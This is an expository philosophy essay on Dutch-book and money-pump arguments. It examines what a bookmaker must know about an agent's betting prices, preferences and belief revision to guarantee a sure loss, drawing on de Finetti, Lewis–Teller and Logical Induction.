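# Who must know what in Dutch-book and money-pump arguments

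## Dutch books, money pumps and the parties to them

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one at a time but that together lose her money whatever happens. A money pump is a sequence of trades that leaves a person paying for something she could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use both devices to argue for standards of rationality, above all that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and that preferences should not run in a circle. The reasoning is much the same in each case. Somebody offers a series of deals to a person who falls short of the standard. She finds each deal acceptable, but together they guarantee her a loss, which seems to show that her beliefs or preferences were at fault.

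How much such a story proves depends on what the people in it know. A bookmaker who doesn't know a person's prices can ruin her only by luck, while one who has already seen the race can take money from anyone, however sensible. Most of the disputed cases fall between these two. The *agent* is the person, group or system whose beliefs or preferences are being tested. The *exploiter* is the party who tries to lead the agent into a sure loss, and is called the *bookmaker* when the deals are bets.

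### Credences and the Dutch book theorem

A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Credences are hard to observe, so the argument uses prices. If a bet pays $20 when some proposition is true and nothing otherwise, and the agent is equally willing to buy or sell it for $9, then $9 is her fair price. Her *betting quotient* is the fair price divided by the prize, here 9/20 or 0.45. Rabinowicz, who gives this example in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, follows the usual practice of identifying the agent's credence with her betting quotient.

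The price an agent will pay for a bet does not always reflect her credence. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that someone who needs a dollar for the bus home may gamble at poor odds to get it. In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, Schwarz describes an agent who is confident that she will buy no bets today. She would be foolish to pay much for a bet on that proposition, since buying it would make it false. The usual remedy is to assume an agent who cares only about money, values each dollar equally, and bets on matters that her betting does not affect.

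Her quotients obey the laws of probability if they meet three conditions. No quotient is negative. A tautology, a statement true by logic alone, gets 1. If two propositions A and B cannot both be true, the quotient for "A or B" is the sum of the quotients for A and for B (additivity). According to the Dutch book theorem, whenever a set of quotients breaks one of these conditions, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees one side a net loss.

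The proof takes the conditions in turn. An agent with a quotient of 0.9 for a tautology will sell a bet for $90 that is certain to cost her $100. An agent with a negative quotient will pay someone to take a bet off her hands, and may have to pay out the prize as well. The argument for additivity uses three bets. Suppose A and B are incompatible and the agent's quotients are 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and 3/4 for "A or B", where additivity requires 1. The bookmaker sells her one bet on A and one on B, each at a price of S/2 for a prize of S (the stake), and buys from her a bet on "A or B" with the same stake for 3S/4.

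| What turns out true | Bet on A, bought | Bet on B, bought | Bet on "A or B", sold | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +S/2 | −S/2 | −S/4 | −S/4 |
| B | −S/2 | +S/2 | −S/4 | −S/4 |
| Neither | −S/2 | −S/2 | +3S/4 | −S/4 |

With a stake of $100, she pays $100 in total for two bets and receives $75 for the third. If A or B comes true, she collects $100 on one bet and owes $100 on another, and if neither does, nobody owes anything. Her $25 loss is therefore fixed before the event takes place. In general, her loss is the stake multiplied by the amount by which the sum of the two separate quotients exceeds the quotient for "A or B". If the quotient for "A or B" is greater than that sum, the bookmaker swaps buying and selling, and she again loses money, as the proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* makes explicit.

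The table has no row in which A and B are both true. If both were true, the agent would win both of the bets she bought and come out 3S/4 ahead, so her loss is guaranteed only because A and B are incompatible. If logic rules out the missing row, anyone can in principle work that out by reasoning alone. If the row is missing only because of a fact about the world that the bookmaker knows and the agent doesn't, she has lost to his private information, and her quotients may be perfectly reasonable.

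In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that if the quotients obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. Without this converse, the original theorem would give little reason to obey those laws. Hájek compares the theorem alone to a warning that people who break a rule will eventually die, when people who keep it will die too.

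### The money pump

Preferences can expose an agent to loss in a similar way. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, since each step up in prestige costs only a little salary. But she prefers assistant to full, because the difference in pay is large. She starts with the full professorship. The dean, who has heard about her preferences, lets her exchange it for the assistant post, then the assistant post for the associate post, then the associate post for the full professorship, paying $20 each time. She ends up with her original contract and $60 poorer, and the dean can offer the same exchanges again.

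Such preferences can have reasons behind them. Gustafsson also describes a coffee drinker who prefers less sugar when she cannot taste the difference. She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but she can taste it between one and three, and then she prefers the sweeter cup. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

The pump depends on the strength of the agent's preferences as well as their order. At each step she must prefer what she is getting by enough to cover the fee, and the fees she has already paid must not change her ranking. Each trade then looks like an improvement to her when it is offered. But in the simplest pump, she would not make all three trades if she knew about them from the start.

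### Existence, exploitation and irrationality

Frank Ramsey, whose 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" is the source of the Dutch book argument, wrote that a person whose beliefs broke the laws of probability "could have a book made against him by a cunning bettor". The remark combines three claims that later writers have often failed to separate: that a losing set of deals exists, that somebody could find it and carry it out, and that being open to it shows that the agent is irrational. These claims differ in what they require people to know.

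A losing set of deals can exist without anyone knowing anything. The Dutch book theorem is a mathematical result about betting quotients and payoffs, and it holds whether or not there are any bookmakers. As Hájek points out, a bumbling idiot or a kindly benefactor who knew nothing about the agent's prices could sell her the bets by accident, and she would lose just as much as she would to the bookmaker people usually imagine, who knows her prices and is after her money. Calling her *susceptible* means that some set of bets at her prices would guarantee her a loss, though she may never meet anyone who offers them.

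Carrying out the scheme on purpose takes knowledge. The bookmaker in the additivity example has to know that the agent's quotients for A and B add up to more than her quotient for "A or B". If he gets the direction wrong and buys where he should sell, she gains S/4 in every case and he takes the sure loss. But a dean who had the professor's preferences backwards would offer her the associate post in exchange for the full professorship, and she would decline even if the trade were free. In the theory, the bookmaker in the betting case usually gets the information he needs. Hájek remarks that at a racetrack the bookie posts the odds, whereas in a Dutch book argument the agent posts them and the clever "bookie" chooses among them. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, likewise has the agent announce her quotients and commit herself to bets at those rates for stakes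 of any size.

Even a well-informed exploiter fails if the agent refuses to bet. Rabinowicz observes that if she considers the three bets as a package, a little arithmetic would show her that she does better by refusing them all. On his view, exploitation works only on agents who settle each deal separately, so the arguments support a conditional conclusion: if an agent wants the convenience of deciding piecemeal, she had better have credences and preferences that make it safe. Schwarz quotes the philosopher David Lewis's quip that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", with which Lewis was also distinguishing a possible loss from a likely one.

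So the charge of irrationality cannot rest on a forecast that the agent will lose money. Armendt answers that the betting story dramatizes a fault already present in the agent's attitudes. A bet on A together with a bet on B, at equal stakes, pays exactly what a bet on "A or B" pays. The agent in the example values this payoff at S when it is described as two bets and at 3S/4 when it is described as one, and the bookmaker only sells it to her at the high price and buys it back at the low one. This argument seems to me not to depend on any prediction about bookmakers, although it does require that the value of two bets together be the sum of their separate values, which critics dispute.

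The loss exposes a fault of this kind only if it comes from the agent's own attitudes and not from facts that someone has kept from her. The exploiter therefore may not rely on anything the agent does not know, a condition called the *equal-information rule*. Armendt's cunning bettor knows the advertised odds but has no information about the world that the agent lacks. Gustafsson sets the same condition for money pumps, because losing to someone who knows more than you is not necessarily a sign of irrationality.

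A bookmaker who knows more than the agent can guarantee that she loses money. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed and only the bookmaker has seen the result. The agent has credence 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in tails, as she should. If the coin landed heads, the bookmaker sells her, for $50, a bet that pays $100 on tails. If it landed tails, he sells her the matching bet on heads. She loses $50 either way, though there is nothing wrong with her credences.

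This is consistent with Hájek's observation that a bookmaker who knows every outcome still cannot expose a coherent agent to a loss come what may, since he can only make her lose in the circumstances that actually obtain. The bookmaker's policy of choosing the bet after seeing the coin wins in every case, although neither of the two bets loses in every case. A fixed package like the three bets on A, B and "A or B" loses whatever happens, so his knowledge of the outcome makes no difference. The equal-information rule matters when the choice or timing of the offers can depend on the facts, so it matters most in *diachronic* Dutch books, whose bets come at different times.

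Rabinowicz also concludes that if the exploiter is following a definite plan, the agent must know it, since the plan is part of what he knows and the argument is supposed to show that she does badly by her own lights, given the information she has. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, writes that the most telling mark of a good Dutch book is that the agent would take the bets and lose even if someone explained the bookmaker's entire strategy to her at the outset. The coin bettor would avoid the loss, because once she knew how the bookmaker picked his bets, she could infer from an offer on tails that the coin had landed heads.

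The rule is hard to apply to logical knowledge. Someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may reasonably give it a credence below 1. A bookmaker who knows of the proof can then buy a bet on the theorem from her, at a price she considers fair, and be certain to profit. Defenders of the Dutch book argument usually avoid such cases by assuming an agent who knows every logical truth and applying the rule only to contingent matters, things that could have been otherwise. That is reasonable for an ideal reasoner, but actual people can sometimes be open to a sure loss only because they haven't learned some piece of mathematics.

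### Who the parties are

The agent normally knows her own credences and preferences. She may or may not know which offers are coming, what the exploiter intends, and how she will think and choose later. The exploiter may know her prices or only guess at them. If his scheme runs over time, he may also need to know how she will change her mind when she learns something new. He may know facts about the world too, but under the equal-information rule he can use only those she also knows.

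A third party sometimes controls which bets the exploiter offers and when. Suppose the man selling bets on the coin has not seen it, but a clerk who has seen it lets through only the bet that the agent will lose. The agent still loses because of superior information, even though the seller knows no more than she does. Conitzer, following Christopher Hitchcock, therefore requires that no part of the process by which bets reach the agent use information unavailable to her.

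When the agent is a group, each member counts as a party, since each may know things that the others do not. Rabinowicz and Luc Bovens set out to construct a Dutch book against a group whose members reason well, start from the same credences and want the same things. All of this is common knowledge among them, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. But each member has different private information and has to decide alone. A bookmaker who deals with all of them could know more than any single member, but nothing beyond what the members know collectively. The equal-information rule, as stated for one person, does not specify whose knowledge he has to match.

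## What a bookmaker must know about an agent's betting prices

To build the three-bet book against an agent who violates additivity, the bookmaker picks two propositions, A and B, that cannot both be true. He compares her quotients for A and for B with her quotient for "A or B" to decide which bets to sell and which to buy. He names prices she will accept, sets equal stakes so that the payoffs cancel, and closes all three deals before any of her prices changes. Apart from the incompatibility of A and B, he relies only on facts about her.

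The bookmaker needs to know less to exploit violations of the other two laws than violations of additivity, because additivity involves three prices. If he knows that the agent would sell a $100 bet on a tautology for some price under $95, he can offer $95 and make a sure $5 without knowing her exact price or any other betting quotient. If he knows that she would pay someone at least $3 to take a bet from her, he can charge her $3 to take it and cannot lose.

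Most writers assume the bookmaker knows all the agent's prices, as Armendt does with his cunning bettor. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, describes a similar bookmaker, who reads a "credence spreadsheet" that lists every claim the agent has a view on and her credence in each. He has no other information, because her coherence is supposed to depend only on her credences.

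However, an agent's credences are also facts about the world, and the bookmaker may know them better than she does. Mahtani's Charlotte has credence 0.75 that London is a capital city, but she is only 80% confident that 0.75 is her credence. The bookmaker knows both numbers and pays her 80 pence for a bet that requires her to pay him £1 if her credence is 0.75. He is certain to win 20 pence. Yet Charlotte seems no more incoherent than someone who doesn't know her own blood group. The bet also breaks the equal-information rule, since it relies on a fact that he can look up and she can't.

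Mahtani proposes hiding the meanings of the claims from the bookmaker. The bookmaker sees their logical structure and the numbers beside them, and a set of bets counts against the agent only if the agent loses money under every interpretation of the non-logical words. Someone with credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all whales are mammals loses 10 pence whatever "whales" means. Charlotte's bet fails the test because, on some readings of "credence", the claim about her is false and she wins.

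This handles Charlotte's case well, but I think it is too lenient in others. "The die landed on five" and "the die landed on six" are incompatible because of what the words mean, and a bookmaker who cannot read them has to allow for both being true. So the additivity book would no longer guarantee a loss, even for an agent who knows how dice work.

### Direction and precision

To guarantee himself a profit, the bookmaker must know whether the agent's quotient for "A or B" is too high or too low, not just that her prices violate additivity. Suppose A and B are mutually exclusive, and he has to choose his sides of the bets before he sees any prices. He knows only that her quotient for "A or B" differs by 1/4 from the sum of her quotients for A and B. If he chooses the wrong sides, she gets the sure gain, and a larger stake makes it larger. If he thinks the quotient is equally likely to be too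 low or too high, he has no reason to prefer one choice of sides to the other.

Sometimes the bookmaker can work out the direction of the agent's error from her other prices. If her quotients for A and B are both 1/2, they already add up to 1, so an upward error of 1/4 would give "A or B" a quotient of 5/4. He could then sell her a $100 bet on "A or B" for $125, without relying on additivity.

He also needs to know the prices fairly precisely, and a short calculation, which is this report's own, shows how precisely. Take the earlier example, with quotients of 1/2, 1/2 and 3/4, but suppose that these are only his estimates and that each true quotient may differ from its estimate by up to e. To be certain that she buys the bets on A and B, he can charge no more than 1/2 − e for each, as a fraction of the stake. To be certain that she sells the bet on "A or B", he must pay at least 3/4 + e.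 His sure profit is therefore

2(1/2 − e) − (3/4 + e) = 1/4 − 3e.

| Possible error in each quotient (e) | He charges for each bet on A and B | He pays for the bet on "A or B" | His sure profit on a $100 stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $75 | $25 |
| 0.02 | $48 | $77 | $19 |
| 0.05 | $45 | $80 | $10 |
| 1/12 | $41.67 | $83.33 | $0 |
| 0.10 | $40 | $85 | −$5 |

The book fails once e reaches 1/12, and larger stakes don't help, because the agent's true quotients might then be 5/12, 5/12 and 5/6, which are additive. For any finite set of bets, the bookmaker can name prices that are certain to be accepted and certain to make him money if and only if no coherent set of quotients fits what he knows.

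The bookmaker needs more precise information about prices when a book involves more propositions. If he takes bets on ten mutually incompatible propositions and a bet that one of them is true, he needs to know eleven prices. When the first ten prices add up to 1/4 more or less than the eleventh, he can safely exploit the difference only if he knows each price to within about 0.023.

He can also learn her prices by making offers. If she refuses to buy a bet at half its prize, her quotient is below 1/2, and he can try a quarter next. Each answer halves the range in which her quotient could lie. Four answers for each quotient, twelve in all, are enough to guarantee him at least a sixteenth of the stake in the example, minus any losses on the test bets. Those bets can be for pennies. This assumes that she answers candidly, that her quotients are the same for penny bets as for $100 bets, and that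 they don't change while he asks.

Armendt defends the last two assumptions as part of the idea of a degree of belief. An agent's belief that a storm is coming should not depend on whether she stands to lose a boat or only to get wet, although she may decide more carefully when the boat is at stake. Beliefs must also last from one moment to the next for there to be much point in talking about them.

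A bookmaker who learns an agent's prices one bet at a time can be misled, because making one bet can change the agent's price for another. Armendt imagines someone with $2 who needs $1 for the bus but would rather take a $6 cab. She will risk $1 to win $6 if a die lands on six, and would accept the same bet on five, but not both, because she might lose both and have to walk home. Hájek describes a man who is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so once he has bet on Labour, his price for a bet on her mood changes. To complete a book against either agent, the bookmaker would have to know about the bus fare or the wife's dislike of political betting, as well as the prices.

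### Posted prices

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti removed much of this uncertainty by requiring the agent to accept bets in either direction. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (Maggis, 2023) translates the central passage of his 1931 essay, in which a person has to run a betting business on certain events and accept any bet on the same terms in either direction. De Finetti's bookmaker is thus the agent whose beliefs are being tested. If her prices break the laws of probability, she is sure to lose, provided that her opponent knows how to exploit the mistake.

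In Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's formulation, the agent posts a price P(X) for each gamble X and must accept β[X − P(X)] as fair for every positive or negative β. If X pays $1 when A is true, β = 100 means that she buys a bet that pays $100 if A is true, and β = −100 means that she sells it. The opponent chooses the βs after seeing the prices, and he has a Dutch book if her total is negative however things turn out. In the additivity example, he chooses β = S for the bets on A and B, and β = −S for the bet on "A or B".

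Because every β can be reversed, a sure loss for the agent on one set of bets is a sure gain for her on the opposite set. Maggis can therefore define coherence as the absence of a sure gain for the person posting the prices and get the same condition. A bookmaker who chooses badly may give the agent that gain. But the prices show him which side to take, and he knows she will accept because she has to trade, so he needs to supply only the logic and the arithmetic.

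De Finetti had another reason for requiring the agent to accept bets in either direction. He thought that someone setting the terms of a single bet might be influenced more by love or fear of risk than by her opinion of the event, and that this requirement would prevent that. But an agent who can guess which side her opponent will take has a reason to post prices that don't match her opinion.

Suppose the agent may leave some prices off the list. Maggis proves a version of de Finetti's theorem that, if the posted prices are coherent, the prices she can safely add for a new gamble form a closed interval. Its lower end is the highest price of any combination of posted gambles that never pays more than the new one, and its upper end is the lowest price of any combination that never pays less. If she has posted only a price of 1/2 for A, she can safely price "A or B" anywhere from 1/2 to 1. If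 she has also posted 1/2 for B, the only safe price is 1.

If an agent posts those two prices but keeps her price of 3/4 for "A or B" private, no one can guarantee a profit against her by betting only at the posted prices. But an opponent can infer that her private price, if wrong, is almost certainly too low. He might offer to buy a $100 bet on "A or B" from her for $90. If she accepts, he can guarantee himself a $10 profit by adding the two posted bets.

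She might also post one price for buying and a higher one for selling, and decline to bet at prices in between, as the statistician Cedric Smith proposed in 1961. Suppose she buys at 0.05 below each of the quotients in the example and sells at 0.05 above. Her opponent can sell her the bets on A and B for $45 each and buy the third bet for $80, so he makes $10, as in the table. If she widened the gap on each side to 1/12, he would make nothing, so a wide enough spread protects her as much as his ignorance of her prices would.

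De Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage thought that such a spread *was* a kind of ignorance. They compared it to knowing only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle (Vicig and Seidenfeld 2011, *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*). We can then give only limits for the triangle's area, though it has a definite one. Likewise, they argued, the agent has a definite probability that she or an observer has not yet worked out.

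Further offers will narrow the spread if it comes only from the bookmaker's ignorance of a definite price, but the agent will keep refusing them if she has no view within the range.

De Finetti and Savage also argued that refusing to bet has a cost. In their example, as Vicig and Seidenfeld retell it in euros, a seller offers 100 tickets that each pay €100 if A is true, priced at €1, €2 and so on up to €100, and 100 more at the same prices that pay €100 if A is false. An agent whose probability for A is 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on A and the 37 cheapest against it. An agent with a lower probability of 0.53 and an upper probability of 0.73 buys only the 53 cheapest on A and the 27 cheapest against it. She ends up €90 worse off than the first agent whether or not A is true, because the twenty extra tickets he buys cost €910 together and are certain to pay €1,000.

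That is a real loss, but she suffers it only because she judges each ticket separately. Vicig and Seidenfeld reject this account of how such an agent would choose, and I agree. If she added up the twenty tickets, she would see a safe profit of €90 and could take it without settling on a probability for A.

### Prices that do not reveal beliefs

Even a complete and coherent price list can mislead an observer about the agent's beliefs, because a dollar may be worth more to her in some circumstances than in others. Suppose an agent spends only euros and thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the dollar will rise to €2, and that otherwise it will be worth €1. She is offered a bet that returns $100 if the dollar rises, and she pays for it in dollars once the result is known. At a price of $50, she gains $50 (worth €100) if the dollar rises and loses $50 (worth €50) if it doesn't, so she expects to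 break even in euros. An observer who took her fair price of $50 as a measure of her belief would wrongly conclude that she thinks the dollar has a 1/2 chance of rising.

Her fair price is $50. If the dollar rises, she makes $50, which is then worth €100. If it doesn't, she loses $50, which is worth €50, but this is twice as likely. Her betting quotient in dollars is therefore 1/2, although her credence is 1/3. If the same bet were in euros, her quotient would be 1/3.

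The agent's two sets of prices are consistent once the exchange rate is included, though a bookmaker who compared them might think she valued the same thing in two ways. He could sell her the $100 bet for $50 and buy from her a €150 bet on the same event for €50, but he would gain nothing. If the dollar rises, he loses $50, worth €100, on the first bet and makes €100 on the second. If it doesn't, he makes $50, worth €50, on the first and loses €50 on the second.

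The bookmaker does not know the agent's utilities, the value she places on outcomes. He does not need to know them to exploit incoherent dollar prices. A loss of $25 in every case hurts her however much a dollar is worth to her in each, as long as she would always rather have more money. He needs to know her utilities only if he wants to say that her *beliefs* are at fault. De Finetti defined probabilities by betting rates, so on his account the two cannot differ. Most later authors, from Savage onwards, have tried to connect betting rates to beliefs by imagining bets whose prizes are worth the same to the agent in every circumstance. That is a further assumption about her, which nobody can infer from her prices.

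### The work of finding a book

A bookmaker who knows all of an agent's betting prices still has to find a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss. With three propositions he can do it in his head. With many, he has to consider every combination of truth and falsehood, and *n* logically independent propositions have 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for thirty propositions.

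Her prices are coherent if he can assign each combination a non-negative probability so that all the probabilities add up to 1 and, for every proposition she has priced, the probabilities of the combinations that make it true add up to her quotient. If no assignment works, a book exists, and a proof that none works also gives the stakes. In the additivity example, A and B must each have probability 1/2, so "A or B" cannot have probability 3/4.

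*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) explains that, by de Finetti's theorem, deciding whether a finite set of prices is coherent is the problem computer scientists call probabilistic satisfiability. It is NP-complete, which means that a correct solution is quick to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a short argument for this. Whenever a suitable assignment exists, there is a small one that a computer can check quickly. If all the prices are 1, coherence checking becomes propositional satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, which is NP-hard.

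That describes the worst case, and a bookmaker needs to find only one mistake. He could check her prices in small groups and stop at the first inconsistent group. But some mistakes don't show up in small groups. Suppose she has a quotient of 1 for each of "exactly one of A and B is true", "exactly one of B and C is true" and "exactly one of A and C is true". Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't. He would find nothing wrong by checking the prices two at a time, yet he can sell her a $100 bet on each for $300 in total and never pay out more than $200.

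Separate buying and selling prices don't make the problem harder in the worst case. *A logic for reasoning about upper probabilities* proves that the corresponding problem for upper probabilities is also NP-complete. Conditional bets, which are called off if some condition fails, can make the problem harder. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, it is PSPACE-complete once the constraints combine bets with different conditions. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones and probably harder.

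Unless the agent knows every logical truth, she faces the same problem when she tries to check her own prices, which is awkward for the idea that incoherence is irrational. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, note that the philosophers Ellery Eells and Ian Hacking both called for a weaker requirement that a limited reasoner could meet.

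### Opponents with limited computing power

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) works out such a requirement in detail. Its agent posts a price every day for each sentence of a formal language, including unsettled mathematical conjectures. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. A separate process slowly publishes proved theorems. The agent's opponents, called traders, see every price up to and including today's, and place orders at today's prices. The time a trader takes to work out a strategy for day *n* must grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

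A trader exploits the agent if his possible losses have a limit and his possible gains do not. The possible values of his holdings on any day are those consistent with the theorems published by then. If the agent keeps pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader can buy a share every day. He spends a limited amount before the proof appears and makes 50 cents a day forever afterwards. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no trader within the time limit can exploit the agent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet it.

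The traders have much the same information as de Finetti's opponent. They see the prices, and the agent must trade with them, but their orders must change smoothly as prices change. This restriction is needed because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents", which is true and worth buying if it costs less than 50 cents, and otherwise false and worth selling. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the agent would have no safe price. If his orders change smoothly, he does nothing at some price between those at which he buys and those at which he sells. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as letting traders see prices only to finite precision.

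The criterion allows the agent to be incoherent for a while. On a particular day, her prices for A, B and "A or B" may violate additivity, and a trader may make some money from it, but she cannot keep making the mistake. Suppose the published theorems show that A and B are incompatible, but her prices settle with the price of "A or B" below the sum of the prices of A and B. A trader could then buy the bet on "A or B" and sell the other two, day after day, and his profits would grow without limit. He would be repeating the three-bet book, after waiting until he could see both the incompatibility and the direction of the error. The criterion rules out such a trader, so her prices must become additive in the limit. Similar arguments establish the other laws of probability.

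The agent also has to notice patterns among theorems before they are proved. Suppose a quick program generates a series of theorems, one a day, each taking far longer to prove than to state. A trader could buy any that were cheap and wait for the proofs. To avoid losing to him forever, she must eventually price each new theorem close to $1 on the day it appears.

In this setting the agent knows a great deal about her opponents. The program that Garrabrant and colleagues construct works through a list of all possible traders, adding more each day, and looks for prices at which their combined orders would produce no trade. It is safe from these traders because it can work out what they would do. An ordinary agent who posts her prices and waits for customers cannot do this.

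The result therefore makes coherence depend on who is betting against the agent. Armendt could reply that valuing the same bet in two ways is a fault whether or not anyone can find it, and that seems right for an ideal reasoner. A reasoner with limited time has more use for knowing which mistakes she can be expected to find. The criterion gives a precise answer for the long run but much less information about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it uses its resources inefficiently and the known guarantees on how fast its prices improve are poor. A bookmaker who has more computing time than the traders, or who is content to win once, may still take money from the algorithm.

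## What a bookmaker must know about how an agent revises beliefs

A bookmaker may profit from a change in an agent's prices even if her prices are coherent both before and after the change. He trades with her before she learns something, reverses the trade afterwards and keeps the difference. To be certain of a profit, he has to know something about how she will respond to the news.

The usual standard for revising beliefs is *Conditionalization*, under which an agent who learns only E should set her new credence in A equal to her old credence in A given E. David Lewis found a Dutch book against agents who follow any other rule. Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis, and Lewis's own account appeared only in 1999.

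### The Lewis–Teller book

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1/5 chance that the racetrack will be wet, and a 1/10 chance that it will be wet and a horse called Juniper will win. Her credence that Juniper will win given a wet track is 1/10 divided by 1/5, or 1/2. She will therefore pay $50 for a *conditional bet* that pays $100 if Juniper wins on a wet track and refunds her $50 if the track is dry.

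She could build the same bet out of two ordinary ones. For $10 she buys a bet that pays $100 if the track is wet and Juniper wins, and for $40 she buys a bet that pays $50 if the track is dry. Together they cost $50 and pay exactly what the conditional bet pays. An agent with coherent prices for ordinary bets is therefore committed to a price for the conditional one.

Now suppose she knows that if the track turns out wet, her credence in Juniper will go to 0.6 instead of 0.5. (The numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on Dutch book arguments, with the prizes multiplied by a hundred.) In the morning, the bookmaker buys the conditional bet from her for $50. He also sells her, for $2, a side bet that pays $10 if the track is wet. If the track is dry, he does nothing more. If it is wet, he sells her an ordinary $100 bet on Juniper for $60, which she then considers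 fair.

| What happens | Side bet on a wet track, bought for $2 | Conditional bet on Juniper, sold for $50 | Afternoon bet on Juniper, bought for $60 | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry track | −$2 | void | no offer | −$2 |
| Wet track, Juniper wins | +$8 | −$50 | +$40 | −$2 |
| Wet track, Juniper loses | +$8 | +$50 | −$60 | −$2 |

On a wet track, the bookmaker sells for $60 what he bought for $50, so he makes $10 whichever horse wins. On a dry track, he would make nothing from Juniper. On the side bet, he loses $8 if the track is wet and wins $2 if it is dry, so he makes $2 overall either way.

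If the agent's credence were going to fall to 0.4 on a wet track, the bookmaker would instead sell her the conditional bet for $50 in the morning and buy it back for $40 in the afternoon. With the side bet unchanged, she would again lose $2 in every case.

### Choosing a side before the evidence arrives

The bookmaker has to decide in the morning whether to buy or sell at the agent's conditional price for Juniper. He can't wait until the afternoon to find out which way her credence has moved, because once she knows that the track is wet, she has a single price for Juniper and nobody can trade with her at the old conditional price.

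The bookmaker can lose money if he guesses wrong. Suppose he buys the conditional bet for $50, expecting her credence to rise, but it falls to 0.4. If he sells the bet at her new price, he loses $10 on Juniper and another $8 on the side bet. He could instead keep the bet, but then whether he makes money depends on whether Juniper wins.

Rescorla (2022), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, says the argument assumes that the bookmaker knows beforehand whether the agent's new credence would be above or below her conditional credence. However, the prize in Rescorla's side bet equals the size of the gap between the two credences. The bookmaker needs to know more than the direction of this gap but less than its exact size.

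Take bets with a prize of $1. Let p be the agent's credence in E, which is neither 0 nor 1, and let c be her price for a conditional bet on A given E. Suppose the bookmaker knows only that if she learns E, her price for A will be at least c + m, where m is some positive amount. He buys the conditional bet for c. If E comes true, he sells her a bet on A for c + m, which she is sure to accept, and so makes m whether or not A is true. He also sells her a side bet on E with a prize of m, for which she pays pm. His profit is then

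- if E is false: pm;
- if E is true: m + pm − m = pm.

He therefore makes pm per dollar of prize in every case. In the horse race, p is 1/5 and m is 0.1, so he makes $2 on a $100 prize. If he knew only that her credence would rise by at least 0.02, he could still guarantee himself 40 cents on the same prize. He doesn't need to know where her credence will end up, how she gets there, or how she would respond to any other evidence.

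If the bookmaker knows which way the agent's credence will move but has no lower bound on how far, he can't guarantee a profit. Whatever prize he puts on the side bet, her credence might rise by so little that his profit on A doesn't cover what he pays out when E is true. If he leaves the side bet out, he can't lose, and he gains if E is true, but he makes nothing if E is false.

If the bookmaker doesn't know the direction of the change, he can't guarantee a profit, even if he knows its exact size. Suppose he knows that a wet track will move her credence in Juniper from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.4, and suppose he can see her new price before he makes his afternoon offers. Consider any package of bets on Juniper and the track that he might sell her in the morning. On a wet track, its expected value to her is a linear function of her credence in Juniper. In the afternoon, she accepts only bets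 that she doesn't expect to make her worse off. So if she is certain to lose overall, the morning package must have a negative expected value at both 0.6 and 0.4, and therefore, by linearity, at 0.5. By similar reasoning, its expected value must also be negative on a dry track, where she revises her credences as she should. She would therefore have judged the package a bad deal in the morning and refused it.

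The bookmaker can guarantee a profit exactly when the agent's conditional price falls outside the range of later prices that the bookmaker considers possible, by some positive margin.

### Agents who follow no rule

This condition supports van Fraassen's point in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Lewis's Dutch book works against an agent who has adopted a rule other than Conditionalization. An agent who waits for the evidence and then makes up her mind has no rule for the bookmaker to exploit, and van Fraassen saw nothing irrational in revising beliefs this way.

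But the absence of a rule protects her only if her possible responses fall on both sides of her conditional price. Suppose she hasn't decided whether a wet track will take her credence in Juniper to 0.6 or to 0.7. The bookmaker still knows that her new credence will exceed her conditional price by at least 0.1, so he can still make his $2. If her credence might go to either 0.4 or 0.6, he can't. In *A Note on Deterministic Updating and van Fraassen's symmetry argument for Conditionalization*, Pettigrew makes the related objection that the standard arguments for Bayesian updating assume, without warrant, that a plan for changing one's beliefs must fix a single response to each piece of evidence.

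An agent may also have habits that she has never made into a rule. Rescorla's version of the argument requires only that she have settled dispositions to respond to evidence. A bookmaker who has watched her at the races for years may know that she overreacts to rain, but if she doesn't know this about herself, the equal-information rule bars him from using it. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia avoids this problem by supposing that the agent realizes in advance what her new credence would be, so that both she and the bookmaker know it.

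An agent can safely announce her rule for revising beliefs if the rule is Conditionalization, although this gives her no reason to announce any rule. Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that an agent who has coherent credences and conditionalizes on what she learns is safe from diachronic Dutch books of this kind. If she will consider a bet fair after learning E, she already considers it fair on the supposition that E is true. The whole series of bets therefore has an expected value of zero or more by her present credences, so it can't lose in every case.

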